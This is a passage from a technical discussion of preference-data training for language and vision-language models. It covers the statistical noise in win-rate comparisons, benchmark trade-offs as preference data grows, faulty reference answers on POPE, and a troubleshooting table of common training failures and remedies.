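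PEPO's win rate of 76.1% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference between two independent results with that standard error would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so doubling the data would have to add around four points, more than many reported gains, before a single comparison could confirm an improvement. Scoring both models on the same prompts lowers this threshold, and repeating the training with other random seeds shows how much of the difference comes from random variation between runs.

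One test is not enough to judge whether more preference data is useful, because skills respond differently to it. When Amirloo and colleagues went from 5,000 VLFeedback pairs to all 80,000, the LLaVABench score rose from 83.1 to 90.6, while the POPE score fell from 86.3 to 81.8. When Lee and colleagues used stronger models for the chosen solutions, mathematics scores barely moved while science and programming scores kept rising, although all the training problems were mathematical. A developer has to decide in advance which losses are acceptable, because otherwise the size of the dataset will depend on which test they choose.

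Flaws in the test can also keep a score flat. Most of Apple's runs scored between 86% and 88% on POPE, regardless of their results on other benchmarks. When Amirloo and colleagues checked 100 of the answers marked wrong, the reference answer was itself wrong or debatable in as many as 20. Correcting a fifth of the errors would raise a score of 88% to about 90%, so faulty reference answers explain only part of the ceiling.

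| Symptom | Likely failure | Remedy | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all attempts at a problem are right, or nearly all are wrong | The problems no longer yield useful pairs | New problems of moderate difficulty | A large supply of problems and reliable labels |
| Rejected answers contain mistakes the policy has stopped making | The pairs are out of date | Online or mixed DPO, or a new batch of samples | Computing time and a judge stronger than the policy |
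| A small subset does as well as the full dataset | Redundant pairs or wrong labels | Selection by contrast and diversity | A judge's rating of every pair |
| Accuracy is high on held-out pairs but near or below chance on pairs from elsewhere | A shortcut feature | Several generators for each kind of prompt, or rejected answers in the style of the chosen ones | Access to more models, or a method such as BDHS |
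| Chosen answers become much less likely and the policy's answers get worse | Probability moves to answers nobody judged | An SFT loss on the chosen answers | Good chosen answers, which the policy may then struggle to surpass |
| The training loss falls while the win rate falls too | Overoptimisation | Fewer updates, chi-squared preference optimisation or PEPO | Chi-squared: pairs from the reference model; PEPO: slower answers and no single model |
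| The best dataset size changes with the learning rate | Too much training in total | A lower learning rate or a smaller dataset | Extra runs |
| One test is flat while others rise | The test's ceiling, or a skill the model already has | More training, judged by tests from other sources | Agreement on which skills matter |
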